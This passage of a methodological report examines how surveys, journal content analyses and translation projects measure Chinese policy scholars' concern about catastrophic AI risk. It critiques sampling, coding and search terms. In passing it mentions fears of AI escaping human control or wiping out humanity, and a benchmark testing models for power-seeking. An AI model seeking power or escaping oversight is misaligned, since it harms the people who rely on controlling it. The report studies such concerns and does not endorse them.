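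Adding more Chinese panellists would not remove the selection bias in the panel. Of the 272 panellists, 98.9 per cent had at least two years' professional experience of work on AI risk. That is a sensible requirement for a study of which risks experts consider most pressing, but it excludes nearly everyone who thinks the subject is not important enough to work on for that long. The rounds of feedback also tend to draw people towards the middle of the group, so measuring how widely scholars disagree would require the first-round answers, given before anyone had seen the summary.

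### Students at Tsinghua and Peking universities

The student poll at least took place in China, where Corvino and Li surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and 7.5 per cent disagreed. The students ranked AI last among the listed possible causes of human extinction. They worried more about AI's use in surveillance and misinformation than about existential risk from it.

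A low rank can't show that elite Chinese students dismiss the danger from AI, any more than it could show dismissal in CISS's lists of security risks. A student who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent from nuclear war and 5 per cent from AI would rank AI lower, while agreeing with the median AI researcher in Grace and colleagues' survey. Another student who considers AI extinction a fantasy would give it the same rank. On the five-step scale, the first student might belong anywhere from "remote" to "priority", while the second belongs at "rejects".

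The students appear to have answered fairly freely. Corvino recalled that none of those they spoke to seemed worried about filling in the survey, and that most were amused because personal surveys are unusual in China. Corvino admits this is only an impression. The ranking is better evidence, since students who were afraid of who might read their answers would probably not complain about surveillance.

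The organisers also don't look like people who wanted a reassuring result. The Jamestown Foundation, the American think tank that published the survey, notes that Li studied AI ethics and had interned at both Concordia AI and CAICT.

### Which way each group is likely to mislead

Policy scholars differ from all these people in ways that should affect their answers.

| Group | Training | Incentives when asked about AI risk | Exposure to Chinese official guidance |
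|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese policy scholars | Law, politics, international relations, security | Advisory posts and state funding favour views that officials can use | High; they read party documents for a living, and a few help to write them |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Machine learning | Weak; the survey is anonymous and careers depend on technical papers | Low for those outside China |
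| Delphi panellists | Mixed, with much governance expertise | Their field grows when others take the risk seriously | Low for most |
| Beijing students (Corvino and Li) | Unfinished | Many will want jobs in a growing industry | Moderate; they take compulsory politics courses but have little reason to read AI policy |

The Delphi panel will overstate policy scholars' concern, because its members were almost required to work on AI risk. It resembles only the few Chinese scholars who already attend AI safety meetings.

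It is less clear whether AI researchers are more or less worried than policy scholars. Their training may make them less worried, since respondents from the humanities and social sciences were somewhat more hesitant in CLAI's surveys, which asked both groups the same questions. However, those differences rested on very few people and concerned whether to develop or pause AI. Inferring policy preferences from risk estimates is a greater danger. Although the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a median extinction risk of at least 5 per cent, only 35 per cent said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38 per cent preferred faster progress. Treating the 5 per cent as a call for restraint therefore overstates support for restraint even among AI researchers. The error will probably be larger for Chinese policy scholars, who work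 in a system that treats failure to develop as a security threat in itself.

By contrast, the students' answers probably understate the concern that scholars now express. The students answered in April 2024, three months before the party leadership called for a system to supervise AI *anquan* and well before Framework 2.0 listed loss of control among the risks that China should manage. A professor of AI law cannot ignore such documents as students can, and once they mention a danger, writing about it becomes safer and sometimes useful. Scholars' private beliefs may have changed much less than what they write.

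The students ranked threats and the Delphi panellists set priorities among AI risks, so their results aren't on a common scale. Chinese policy scholars may well fall somewhere between the two groups, but the results can't serve as lower and upper bounds on the share of scholars concerned about catastrophic AI risk.

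## What do readings of journals and media show about how common the concern is?

Polls have mostly missed China's policy scholars, but these scholars publish a great deal, and researchers have searched Chinese journals, newspapers and social media for writing about AI. None of these researchers appears to have published the share of Chinese policy articles that treat an AI catastrophe as a serious danger. Those who looked for extreme risk collected quotations, and those who counted articles used categories too broad to isolate it.

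### How a content analysis produces a share

Content analysis means sorting a defined body of texts into categories by written rules, so that others can repeat the count. Suppose an analyst wants to know how many Chinese law and politics articles on AI treat catastrophic risk as serious. The analyst first defines the body of texts, or corpus, such as everything on AI that a named list of journals published between 2023 and 2025. The analyst then searches a database for these articles and checks whether the search terms miss many relevant ones. If there are too many to read, the analyst draws a random sample. Coders follow written rules on what belongs in each category and how to treat hard cases. Two people code the same articles independently, and the analyst measures how often they agree before reporting the share of articles in each category.

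Simple agreement is misleading when most articles fall into one category. Suppose two coders read 100 articles and each marks 10 as "serious", but only five of those are the same. They still agree on 90 articles, the five they both marked and the 85 they both left unmarked. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. Two coders who each marked a random tenth of the articles would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Analysts usually want at least about 0.7, so they would rewrite the coding rules after a score of 0.44.

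### The "influential minority"

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) comes closest to the subject of catastrophic risk. It compiles public statements about advanced AI from Chinese and American leaders. For China, Wasil and Durgin began by searching for 通用人工智能, the usual term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which led them to further terms such as 生存风险 ("existential risk") and 对齐 ("alignment", or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). They gave priority to officials, senior faculty at top universities and others likely to advise the government, and focused on statements that acknowledged extreme risks.

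They concluded that "some influential minority of Chinese scholars" had expressed concern about existential risk. The people they quoted were bound to be influential, since the two chose them for their influence. "Minority" may well be right, but they did not count how many scholars they had read or how many had written about advanced AI without expressing concern.

This kind of search cannot be used to estimate the share of Chinese scholars who fear an AI catastrophe. Whether the share were 5 per cent or 60 per cent, the search would find enough senior people with quotable warnings to fill a short paper, and the paper would look much the same.

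Wasil and Durgin don't claim to measure how common the concern is. They describe their approach as "not meant to be systematic or comprehensive" and say they did not aim to characterise debates about how likely or plausible the risks are. Their search did not cover a professor who had called superintelligence a fantasy. A reader would be mistaken to cite their phrase as a measurement of opinion.

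Their paper also contains little about policy scholars. Of the 12 Chinese quotations it prints on safety and international cooperation, seven come from official documents and five from AI scientists and other technical experts, including Zeng Yi and the Peking University group behind the 2021 paper on self-improving AI. None comes from a scholar of law, politics or international relations. The search terms probably contributed to this, since a lawyer or security analyst could worry about catastrophe without using a technical word like "alignment".

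A search for warnings can also misrepresent the people it finds. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay, describes an early paper by the AI scientist Huang Tiejun, who later co-wrote the 2021 warning. In the early paper, Huang hoped that a "super brain" would be less narrow-minded than humanity and would help people transcend their physical limits, but he admitted that it might be a devil. Someone collecting statements about risk would include the 2021 paper and could easily leave out the earlier one.

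The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, has applied a more transparent version of the method to a related question. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether Chinese scientists doubt that systems like ChatGPT can lead to general AI. Keyword searches in Chinese and English for papers published since 2021 produced 35 documents, and web searches added 43. The lead analyst rejected 15 of the 78 as off topic. A subject expert reviewed the remaining 63 and highlighted 24 as examples of research on the weaknesses of large language models.

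The team at least reports how many papers it examined, but 24 out of 63 does not mean that 38 per cent of Chinese AI scientists are sceptics. The expert was choosing examples, and the count does not show which of the other 39 papers disagreed and which ignored the question. Researchers also work on the weaknesses of technologies they believe in. Hannas and colleagues concluded that "an influential part" of China's AI community shares these misgivings, but this phrase, like Wasil and Durgin's very similar one, does not indicate how many people do.

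### Counts of journal articles

For *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* (2022), Zhu searched China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's main database of academic journals, for 人工智能伦理 ("AI ethics"). The search covered articles published from 2011 to 2020 in the social science journals of a leading Chinese citation index. It returned 328 articles, including 289 from 2020 alone. Zhu removed the irrelevant ones, read the remaining 262 line by line, and recorded which ethical issues each discussed. The shares below assume that Zhu counted each article at most once per issue.

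| Issue | Articles | Share of 262 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 99 | 38% |
| Equality | 95 | 36% |
| Human agency | 88 | 34% |
| Responsibility | 58 | 22% |
| Security | 50 | 19% |
| Freedom | 49 | 19% |
| Autonomy | 42 | 16% |
| Unemployment | 41 | 16% |
| Legality | 39 | 15% |
| Transparency | 37 | 14% |

This is a count out of a known number of articles, and their authors are much closer to being policy scholars than the respondents in most surveys are. Only seven articles had an author from the natural sciences, engineering or mathematics. The rest came from the social sciences and philosophy, and the 198 institutions involved covered every provincial-level area.

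The list has no category for catastrophe or extinction. The "human agency" category included what happens if AI reaches a "singularity", the point at which it surpasses human intelligence, but also whether somebody could marry an AI and whether an AI could be a moral agent. Nearly half of the security codes concerned national security, which included fears that AI would speed up an arms race and cause wars, but also fake news spread by hostile powers. The share of articles that discussed a catastrophe could therefore be a few per cent or more than a third. Zhu describes one group of scholars that debates the long-term future of general or superintelligent AI and another that deals with present-day algorithms, but doesn't say how large either group is.

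Zhu acknowledges that the search would miss scholars who write about the same concerns under "governance" (治理) instead of "ethics", and that its results change as the database is updated. Policy scholars are the most likely to write about "governance". The same search returned 332 articles in July 2021 and many more by January 2022, partly because journals had delayed sending some articles to CNKI. Zhu, the only author, describes no second coder, so there is no agreement score (kappa) to show whether another reader would have found the same 88 articles on agency.

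*Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics* (Jiang 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Helsinki, uses categories closer to catastrophic risk. Jiang searched CNKI for articles from 2015 to 2024 that combined "artificial intelligence" with either of two Chinese words for ethics or morality, and found 2,339. Jiang kept the 158 from science journals and roughly the most relevant third of the much larger social science group, which left 844 after a check of titles. The coding list had 13 issues, including "uncontrollability" (不可控性) and "severe harms".

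Jiang asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to answer yes or no to whether each article discussed each issue. Agency and privacy were among the most common issues. Chinese articles stressed security and uncontrollability more than articles from the European Union did, and Chinese science authors wrote about severe harms more often after 2020. So the possibility of AI escaping human control, or at least human understanding, is a familiar topic in Chinese writing on AI ethics.

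Familiarity with the concern is weak evidence of belief in it, however. An article that mocked the idea of uncontrollable AI would be counted as a "yes", just like one that demanded emergency laws, so the "yes" count combines answers from every step of the five-step scale. The definitions are also broad. "Uncontrollability" covers behaviour that people cannot understand, which describes most of today's systems, and "severe harms" covers psychological injury as well as autonomous weapons.

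The machine coding was also least accurate on Chinese social science articles from 2020 to 2024, the group most likely to include work by policy scholars. Jiang checked the model against 78 hand-coded articles, at most ten from each combination of region, subject and period. Jiang scored it using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a coder misses real cases or reports false ones. Jiang treated 0.65 as good, and this group averaged 0.38. On "public education", a topic Jiang then dropped, the model found every article that discussed it, but about six in seven of its "yes" answers were wrong.

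Jiang tried to correct the remaining errors, but the correction could do little. In effect, it kept every "yes" for a topic in a group of articles if the model's accuracy there was at least 0.5, and deleted them all if it was lower. If the model overcounted a topic by half, the corrected count would usually still be too high by the same amount.

Neither study looks at policy scholars separately, and even if they did, the share of articles about catastrophe could differ from the share of scholars who write about it. Suppose 60 scholars write 100 articles on AI. Five write nine each, all about catastrophe, and the other 55 write one each about something else. Then 45 per cent of the articles are about catastrophe, but only 8 per cent of the scholars wrote them. An analyst can fix this by counting each author once, but must then decide how to classify authors who change position.

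Chinese international relations journals are an obvious place to look for scholars' views on catastrophic AI risk, but nobody seems to have used them to track those views. Feng, He and Li used five Chinese journals to track opinion on other subjects.

### Counts of newspapers and social media

The largest media count, *Contested Chinese dreams of AI* (Zeng, Chan and Schäfer, 2022), covers around 140,000 articles about AI from 2015 to 2018. It compares articles on the website of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, with articles from public accounts on WeChat. The two were similar, although the researchers had expected WeChat authors to challenge the official view. Companies and government bodies dominated both, most of the discussion was about AI's economic potential, the tone was strongly positive, and there was little critical debate. On the People's Daily site, the researchers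 found no prevalent topic on social or ethical questions.

Because there were so many articles, the team (led by Jing Zeng, a communication researcher in Zurich, not Zeng Yi) relied partly on topic modelling, in which software groups words that tend to appear together and estimates how much of each article belongs to each group. The technique is good at finding large themes but poor at finding rare ones. If one article in 500 had been about human extinction, those 280 articles would quite possibly have been too few to form their own topic. The team measured tone by dividing the number of positive words in an article by the number of negative ones, so a cheerful article with one frightening paragraph would still score as positive.

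A study of WeChat and the question-and-answer site Zhihu by Mao and Shi-Kupfer gave a different impression. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, they found a broad range of concerns about AI, and most of the WeChat authors came from academia, the media or industry. Zhu says they also found many internet users worrying about humanity in the long run. Zhu suggests that their findings differ from those of Zeng and colleagues because the studies looked at different platforms or because the ethics debate grew in later years. The choice of texts is probably a bigger reason. Mao and Shi-Kupfer studied discussion of AI and ethics, where one would expect worries, while Zeng and colleagues included AI articles of every kind, such as product news.

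The same caution applies to a more recent count. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026), an article for AI Frontiers, examines 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays about superintelligence, including "AI 2027" and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Duff described the coverage as serious and sympathetic, and found that 85 per cent of the sources took no position on the essays' arguments, which leaves only about nine that did. The coverage shows that Chinese readers can easily find these arguments. But every source was included because it discussed an essay on superintelligence, so the count can't show how much of Chinese technology coverage does.

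### One article, four possible codes

In November 2023 two philosophers at Xiamen University published an article that shows how hard it can be to classify a paper. In the abstract of *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, Wang and Ma (2023) say that AGI "represented by ChatGPT" is impossible in principle. They also promise a forecast of "potential risks" and an argument that people and AI can live together in harmony. A coder working from the abstract might reasonably choose "rejects", because Wang and Ma say the dangerous technology can't exist, or "listed", because they mention risks without emphasizing them.

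The full text reads very differently. Its argument against AGI is about definitions. Wang and Ma argue that an AI exactly as intelligent as a person could not be told apart from a human mind, and they compare this to the ancient puzzle of how many hairs a man must lose before he is bald. But people can recognise a bald man without knowing the exact number, and they could likewise recognise an AI far cleverer than themselves. Wang and Ma therefore consider superintelligence possible. They think it will inevitably appear and that it may enslave humanity or wipe it out. They end by writing that this may be the best and the last time to act.

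| What Wang and Ma write | Step it suggests when read alone |
|---|---|
| AGI is impossible in principle. | Rejects |
| The risk of losing control (失控) is growing; for example, apps eavesdrop on their users. | Listed |
| Safeguards should promote the healthy development of AI. | Serious but subordinate |
| Superintelligence threatens human survival, and now may be the last time to act. | Priority |

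Requiring coders to read the whole article and to code the danger from any future AI, whatever the author calls it, would remove some of this disagreement. Those rules eliminate "rejects" and "listed". The choice between the top two steps is closer, because Wang and Ma never say what should happen if safety and growth conflict. But they want the state to legislate quickly and place necessary limits on AI's development, which would require some sacrifice, so "priority" seems the better fit.

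Even if readers agreed on how to code each paper, the scale wouldn't show whether two scholars at the same step would support the same law. Wang and Ma fear extinction, but they also propose dropping the principle that AI must only obey people, and recommend giving machines compassion and recognising them as moral agents. Many people who share their fear would regard that advice as dangerous.

If a tenth of a corpus consisted of articles like this one, coding from abstracts instead of full texts could change the share of articles coded as "priority" by ten percentage points. Jiang's thesis used full texts because, in pilot trials, sorting articles by keyword rules or from their abstracts gave unreliable results compared with coding by hand.

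### How the search terms change the count

Researchers can only code the articles their search finds. Wang and Ma write about threats to human survival and about human extinction (人类灭绝), but they never use 生存风险, one of the terms Wasil and Durgin added to their search. In *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问*, the Fudan University philosopher Wang Xingfu (2023) asks whether an AI with human-like consciousness might push people off their "throne" and take it for itself. This is recognisably the same worry, but a search for the standard terms could easily miss it.

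Two Chinese translations of "existential risk" cause different errors in keyword searches. 生存风险 literally means "survival risk", and business writers also use it for companies that may go bankrupt. Some authors instead use 存在风险, which in everyday Chinese means "there are risks", so a search for it would return articles on faulty medical software and leaking databases. An analyst who searched only for 生存风险 would probably count too few articles about human extinction, and one who added 存在风险 without reading the results would count far too many.

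The starting term, 通用人工智能, is also ambiguous. Hannas and colleagues note that translators render it as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on context. It can appear in both a city government's plan to support general-purpose chatbots and a philosopher's essay on superhuman minds.

*Anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", is a worse search term, as three Chinese articles written after ChatGPT appeared show. The abstract of Chen (2023), *超越 ChatGPT* ("Beyond ChatGPT"), lists the problems of generative AI as unemployment, inequality, monopoly, copyright, *anquan* and privacy, ethics, and energy use. *A Reshaped World*, CSIS's translation of an article by scholars at Huaqiao University on AI and national security (national *anquan*), discusses how leadership in AI affects productivity, the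 balance of power and control over information. The third article, by Wang and Ma, is the only one of the three known to discuss human extinction at length, but it uses *anquan* only in the body. A search for *anquan* in titles and abstracts would therefore find the first two articles and miss the third.

The usual way to measure how many relevant articles each keyword misses is to collect every article on AI from the chosen journals, draw a random sample, and have coders note which terms each article uses for catastrophe. This is slow, which may be why nobody has published such a study.

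### Why silence is not disbelief

However good the search, most articles in such a corpus would probably not mention catastrophe, but that wouldn't show that their authors are unconcerned. Chen's abstract doesn't mention loss of control or extinction, but its topic is the effects of generative AI on consumers and industry, and an economist can believe that AI might kill everyone and still write about monopoly. A lawyer writing a 15-page article on who owns an AI-generated image has even less reason to bring it up.

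Writers can leave out subjects they know about. Duff found that competition between the United States and China was a central theme of all four Western essays, but only 43 per cent of the Chinese sources mentioned it. One financial news service translated Amodei's essay almost completely but dropped the paragraph that named the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. These writers plainly knew about the subject, and Duff thinks they most likely chose to avoid it. In the journals, Zhu found that scholars' examples of AI scandals mostly involved foreign companies such as Google and Facebook, and that scholars seldom discussed government uses such as surveillance. Chinese scholars almost certainly know about surveillance at home, and editors as well as authors affect what gets printed.

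Articles that don't mention catastrophic risk therefore need their own category. Suppose that in 100 articles coders find eight that treat the risk as serious, two that dismiss it and 90 that don't mention it. One writer could report that 8 per cent of articles express concern, and another that 80 per cent of those taking a position do. Both would be correct about the articles, but neither figure measures the views of the 90 authors who didn't mention the risk. They could all consider it serious or all dismiss it.

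## What do translation and tracking projects pick up, and what do they leave out?

Foreign analysts learn about Chinese scholars' views on AI risk mostly from newsletters, translation sites and annual reports, since few analysts read Chinese journals in bulk. The editors of these projects decide which texts are worth translating into English. Their selections can prove that somebody in China holds a position, and roughly when people began to voice it. They don't show how many scholars hold it, though readers are often tempted to use them to judge that.

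### How a text reaches a foreign reader

A Chinese article can influence an analyst in Washington only after someone notices it, judges it important, and translates or summarises it, and other writers cite the English version. Zeng Yi's remark that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants went through all four steps. Concordia AI published it in March 2024 on chineseperspectives.ai, its site of translated expert views. MIRI's memo of promising signals now includes the remark and cites only Concordia's page for it.

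Which events get noticed depends partly on who attends them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* mentions that Concordia staff were in the audience when Premier Li Qiang opened the 2025 World AI Conference. By contrast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that no American outlet covered the opening of a safety institute at China's top university.

Editors judge importance in different ways. Jeffrey Ding lets ChinAI's readers vote on what he translates. In one vote he hoped for an article called "The People who Resist AI", but readers overwhelmingly chose a CAICT report on AI *anquan*. The independent translator behind *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* chose leading figures because their comments might give clues to policy. Either method would pick up a typical lecturer's article only by luck.

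Slight preferences compound over the four steps, even if nobody involved is careless or dishonest. Suppose Chinese scholars publish 1,000 articles on AI in a year, and 50 of them treat catastrophe as a serious danger. If each of those 50 is twice as likely as any other article to get through each step, it is 16 times as likely to get through all four. The 50 would then carry as much weight as 800 ordinary articles, alongside the other 950, and make up about 46 per cent of what foreign readers see cited (800 ÷ 1,750) instead of 5 per cent.

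The people who run these projects also read one another's work, so their accounts are less independent than they look. *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia's 2024 report, notes that Ding had recommended the previous edition in ChinAI and that Concordia had briefed over a dozen organisations on it, including the Brookings Institution and Google DeepMind. Two English sources that agree about Chinese opinion may both depend on the same few readers in Beijing.

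Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, does cover policy scholars. The expert section of one issue from late 2025 included two journal essays, one by Xiao Xi on biosafety and one by the legal scholar Zhou Hui. Chinese journals publish far more than that. Zhu's narrow search for articles on AI ethics found 289 published in 2020 alone, before ChatGPT existed, or about 24 a month.

Zhou's essay also shows how emphasis can shift in a summary. Most of the essay argued for a comprehensive AI law. Concordia headed its summary with his proposal that the state should be able to halt AI development in extreme cases, but told readers that catastrophic risk was not the essay's main focus. Anyone who cites the heading without that caveat will misrepresent what the essay is mainly about.

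### Concordia AI's two kinds of evidence

Concordia AI published its first report on AI safety in China in October 2023 and has updated it each year since. According to Concordia, the 2026 edition came out in July with a companion website. The 2024 edition is useful to examine because it collects evidence in two quite different ways.

The technical research section of Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* draws on a database of papers from April 2023 to May 2024. Concordia included only papers that had substantial contributions from Chinese authors and studied large models or AI for scientific research. It then looked at each paper's last two or three authors, who usually guide the work, and counted a research group as "key" if one of its members was in that position on at least three papers.

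These rules let readers check the results. The number of key groups fell from 13 to 11 even though output rose from about six papers a month to nearly 15. Concordia explains that it removed five groups by applying a stricter standard, merged two into one, and added four (13 − 5 − 1 + 4 = 11). Readers can also see a weakness in the rules, which would start counting a researcher who switched from small models to large ones, even if that researcher had not become any more worried about AI.

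The number of Chinese AI safety papers has kept growing. Concordia counted about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). But these are technical papers, so their growth is almost no evidence of what lawyers or security analysts think.

The expert section of the 2024 edition has no such rules. It groups notable statements under four themes: "red lines" that AI must not cross, funding for safety research, biosecurity, and warnings in Communist Party venues. It doesn't state whose writing Concordia read or how many scholars had written about AI without warning of any risks.

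The biosecurity section, for example, is headed "all actors who have weighed in are influential policy advisors" and lists three: the director of a university biosafety centre, a researcher at a think tank under the State Council, and CAICT. This may be because no obscure scholar had written about AI and biological weapons, or because several had and Concordia hadn't noticed them because they were obscure.

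The body of Concordia's report describes the experts who agreed on red lines, at a dialogue with foreign scientists, as a "small but influential group". "Small" refers to the people who took part, and doesn't indicate how many others would have agreed if asked. The executive summary, which far more people will read, omits the group's size and refers only to "Chinese experts".

### Concordia's interests

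In the same report, Concordia says that it has no government affiliation or funding, that it hosts forums and advises on policy in China, and that it has taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, none of them connected with the report. Its mission probably influences what it notices more than the fees do. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, wrote a *Time* op-ed headlined "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*.

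Still, Concordia publishes findings that don't suit that message. In the 2024 edition, it found that China's top leaders were promoting development and *anquan* together "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues". In the newsletter, it observed that official accounts of the main sessions at the 2025 World Internet Conference barely mentioned AI, and concluded that experts, not political leaders, were behind the discussion of extreme risks there.

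Concordia also helps to create some of the evidence it reports. In June 2023 it co-hosted a full-day forum on AI safety at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Four months later, the executive summary of its first report, reproduced in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, cited in-depth discussions at that conference as a sign that expert concern had become "more mainstream". Sheehan lists what is evidently the same forum as one sign that Chinese views were changing.

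Similarly, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) credits a framework for managing extreme risks to Shanghai AI Laboratory, as part of its evidence that China has a community concerned with these risks. Concordia appears to have co-written that framework. Eminent Chinese scientists chose to take part in the forum and the framework, so both are evidence that these scientists take the subject seriously, but weaker evidence of what Chinese experts would be discussing if Concordia didn't exist.

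### Party newspapers as a signal

Tracking projects often treat where a warning appears as evidence in itself. In late 2023 Gao Wen wrote two articles for newspapers under the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, and the party's Publicity Department. In them he mentioned the risk that artificial general intelligence could lead to human extinction. Zhu Songchun, who directs an AI institute in Beijing, spoke about loss of control to delegates of the national political advisory body. In its 2024 report, Concordia presents the articles and the talk as a sign that such warnings had spread from scientific audiences to party elites.

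This inference is reasonable within limits. Editors of a party newspaper are unlikely to print a view that the leadership finds unacceptable, so Gao's articles show that a senior scientist could bring up extinction in front of officials in 2023, but not that the officials agreed. Gao and Zhu are also AI scientists with unusual access, and Gao had already lectured the Politburo, so editors might well have rejected the same article from a law lecturer.

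Published statements also become weaker evidence of what scholars think once the leadership adopts the same idea. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that measures were needed to "forestall loss of control". A scholar who now uses the phrase in a party newspaper may sincerely hold the view or may be following Xi.

Analysts who treat an article's venue as evidence should also count the articles that weaken their conclusion. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI risks in a journal affiliated with the internet regulator. Lee reports that Chen listed six kinds of risk and began with political security, including hostile forces using fake video and automated accounts to stir up unrest.

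Scholars' views may also be a weak guide to policy. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says Chinese academics still argue intensely about AI governance, but many of their discussions seem to have little effect on policymaking. If that is right, a tracker that selects scholars for their influence covers a narrower range of views and may not be much better at anticipating policy.

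### What projects with other purposes find

Many other projects put Chinese texts into English without looking for warnings about AI. ChinAI covers almost any Chinese writing about AI. CSIS's Interpret: China and CSET translate texts on policy and security. Sinification follows debates among Chinese academics, mostly about international relations. Pekingnology carries translations and interviews on politics and the economy, and Tracking People's Daily summarises the Communist Party's newspaper.

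The general-interest projects seem to pick up less discussion of extinction than Concordia does, but the evidence is limited. The closest thing to a fair comparison is CAICT's November 2025 report on AI *anquan*, which both Concordia and Ding covered.

| | AI Safety in China | ChinAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main point about the report | CAICT acknowledges loss of control over artificial general intelligence but gives it medium-to-low priority | Chinese scholars and policymakers follow global AI governance closely |
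| Other points | Most coding models lack safeguards against misuse; CAICT doesn't discuss biological or nuclear risks | Attacks that bypass safeguards; criminal tools; hallucination rates; low-quality AI content |
| Closest reference to AI escaping control | The priority ranking itself | "Value alignment lapses", listed as an unknown risk |

Ding seems to have worked from a slide version of the report, and this issue covered only the first half, so the ranking may have come later. Still, someone who read only this issue would learn that Chinese experts worry about hallucination, but would have little idea that CAICT had ranked loss of control at all.

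Ding also noticed that CAICT's safety benchmark tested in April 2024 whether models sought power or showed hostility to humanity, but that by May 2025 its quarterly update reported only hallucination. A search for warnings would miss this change, so trackers should record when a concern stops appearing as well as when it first appears.

In their commentaries on four CSIS translations, Arcesati and Creemers similarly discuss censorship, rivalry with the United States, crime and unemployment, but don't mention human extinction. But only one of the four texts was by university scholars. The others were a CAICT white paper, remarks by a vice minister and an account of a cabinet meeting.

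In September 2026 two analysts emphasised different stories from much the same month of news. Concordia led one issue of its newsletter with the AI regulator's warning about loss of control and biological risks. Lee, who writes for an American organisation concerned with strategic competition, mentioned that warning but gave more space to Chen's essay on political security. Lee concluded that China has a "smaller" community concerned with extreme risks, with far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies, which is a judgement about power and doesn't rest on a count of scholars.

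The general-interest projects aren't a neutral baseline either. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) looks at the internet regulator's standards and warns that parts of the official idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. An organisation that studies propaganda will naturally find texts about political control. Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit that promotes cooperation on extreme AI risks, has a newer tracker, introduced in *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin*. It is likely to notice many of the same texts as Concordia because the two share a purpose, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

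### What translation changes

A translator can change a claim without making an obvious mistake. In the official English version of its July 2024 decision on AI *anquan*, the party calls on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates this more directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." Oversight could mean little more than watching, whereas regulation suggests binding rules. Both versions also translate *anquan* as "safety", although the Chinese word can also mean "security".

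The translation of the same word affects what readers think a document is about. CSET gave a 2024 Chinese standard for generative AI the English title *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Concordia calls it a "security" standard and explains that it mostly deals with content and only briefly mentions dangers such as deception and self-replication. Someone searching titles for evidence of AI safety policy would include the standard under CSET's title but might skip it if the title said "security" instead.

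DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* cautions readers about the Mandarin term behind "safety" and notes that the institute, CnAISDA, is unusual in giving development a prominent place alongside safety. ChinAI prints the Chinese for "value alignment lapses" beside the English so that readers can check the translation. Ding also questioned the original text's claim that DeepSeek beat ChatGPT at Chinese chess, because he thinks the game was ordinary chess.

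Translation errors are easier to catch in official documents, which often have an official English version and one or two unofficial ones. A journal article by a provincial law professor rarely gets even an English summary, and when it does, readers who don't know Chinese have nothing to compare the summary with.

### How Carnegie inferred a shift

Sheehan's 2024 article for the Carnegie Endowment is the most careful attempt to infer a change in Chinese views from material of this kind. He starts with AI scientists such as Gao and Andrew Yao, who spoke about AI safety more often and more urgently in 2023. He then looks for the same ideas in official texts, from a ministry committee's ethical norms up to Xi's 2023 initiative and the 2024 party decision. Because senior scientists have a strong influence on Chinese policymaking, he takes this sequence as "mounting evidence" that China shares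 the concern about extreme risks.

Sheehan includes mixed evidence. He notes that China's early AI regulations were about online content, and that its officials' fear of exclusion from international rule-making gave China another reason to sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at Britain's 2023 summit. One official commentary on the 2024 decision discussed jobs and privacy, while an op-ed in the People's Daily called for research into "frontier safety technology". At that year's World AI Conference, Gao described artificial general intelligence as distant, but Yao wanted research to shift urgently towards safety.

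A growing number of alarmed statements can still give a false impression of how widespread concern is. Chinese writing about AI of every kind surged after ChatGPT. If alarmed articles went from 2 in 100 to 20 in 1,000, an analyst would see ten times as many, but their share would be the same. The same people also appear repeatedly. The article mentions Yao as a public speaker, a co-author of a joint paper with Western scientists, a signatory of two joint statements, an adviser to an international report and a conference speaker. These appearances are good evidence that Yao is worried, but they add only one person to a count of worried people. Xue Lan is the only policy scholar Sheehan names.

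His evidence therefore supports the claim that extreme risks had become more prominent among top scientists and in party documents, but not the broader claim that "China's views" had changed. Unlike most trackers, he also named in advance what would strengthen his case. He wrote that a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes would be an even stronger signal. CnAISDA launched six months later, but it had no staff or budget of its own, so it only partly met that condition.

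### MIRI's case for cooperation

MIRI's memo uses similar material for a different purpose. Its stated aim is to show a Chinese "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI" through the words of officials and other well-known people. The version of 13 October 2026 has 13 entries, four of which feature Zeng Yi. The only policy scholars it names are Xue Lan and Xiao Qian of CISS.

The memo includes no contrary evidence, although contrary statements were easy to find. According to Lee, in September 2026 China's foreign ministry dismissed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". When MIRI updated the memo the following month, it added a Chinese standards document from September that discusses self-improving AI, but it did not add the foreign ministry's response.

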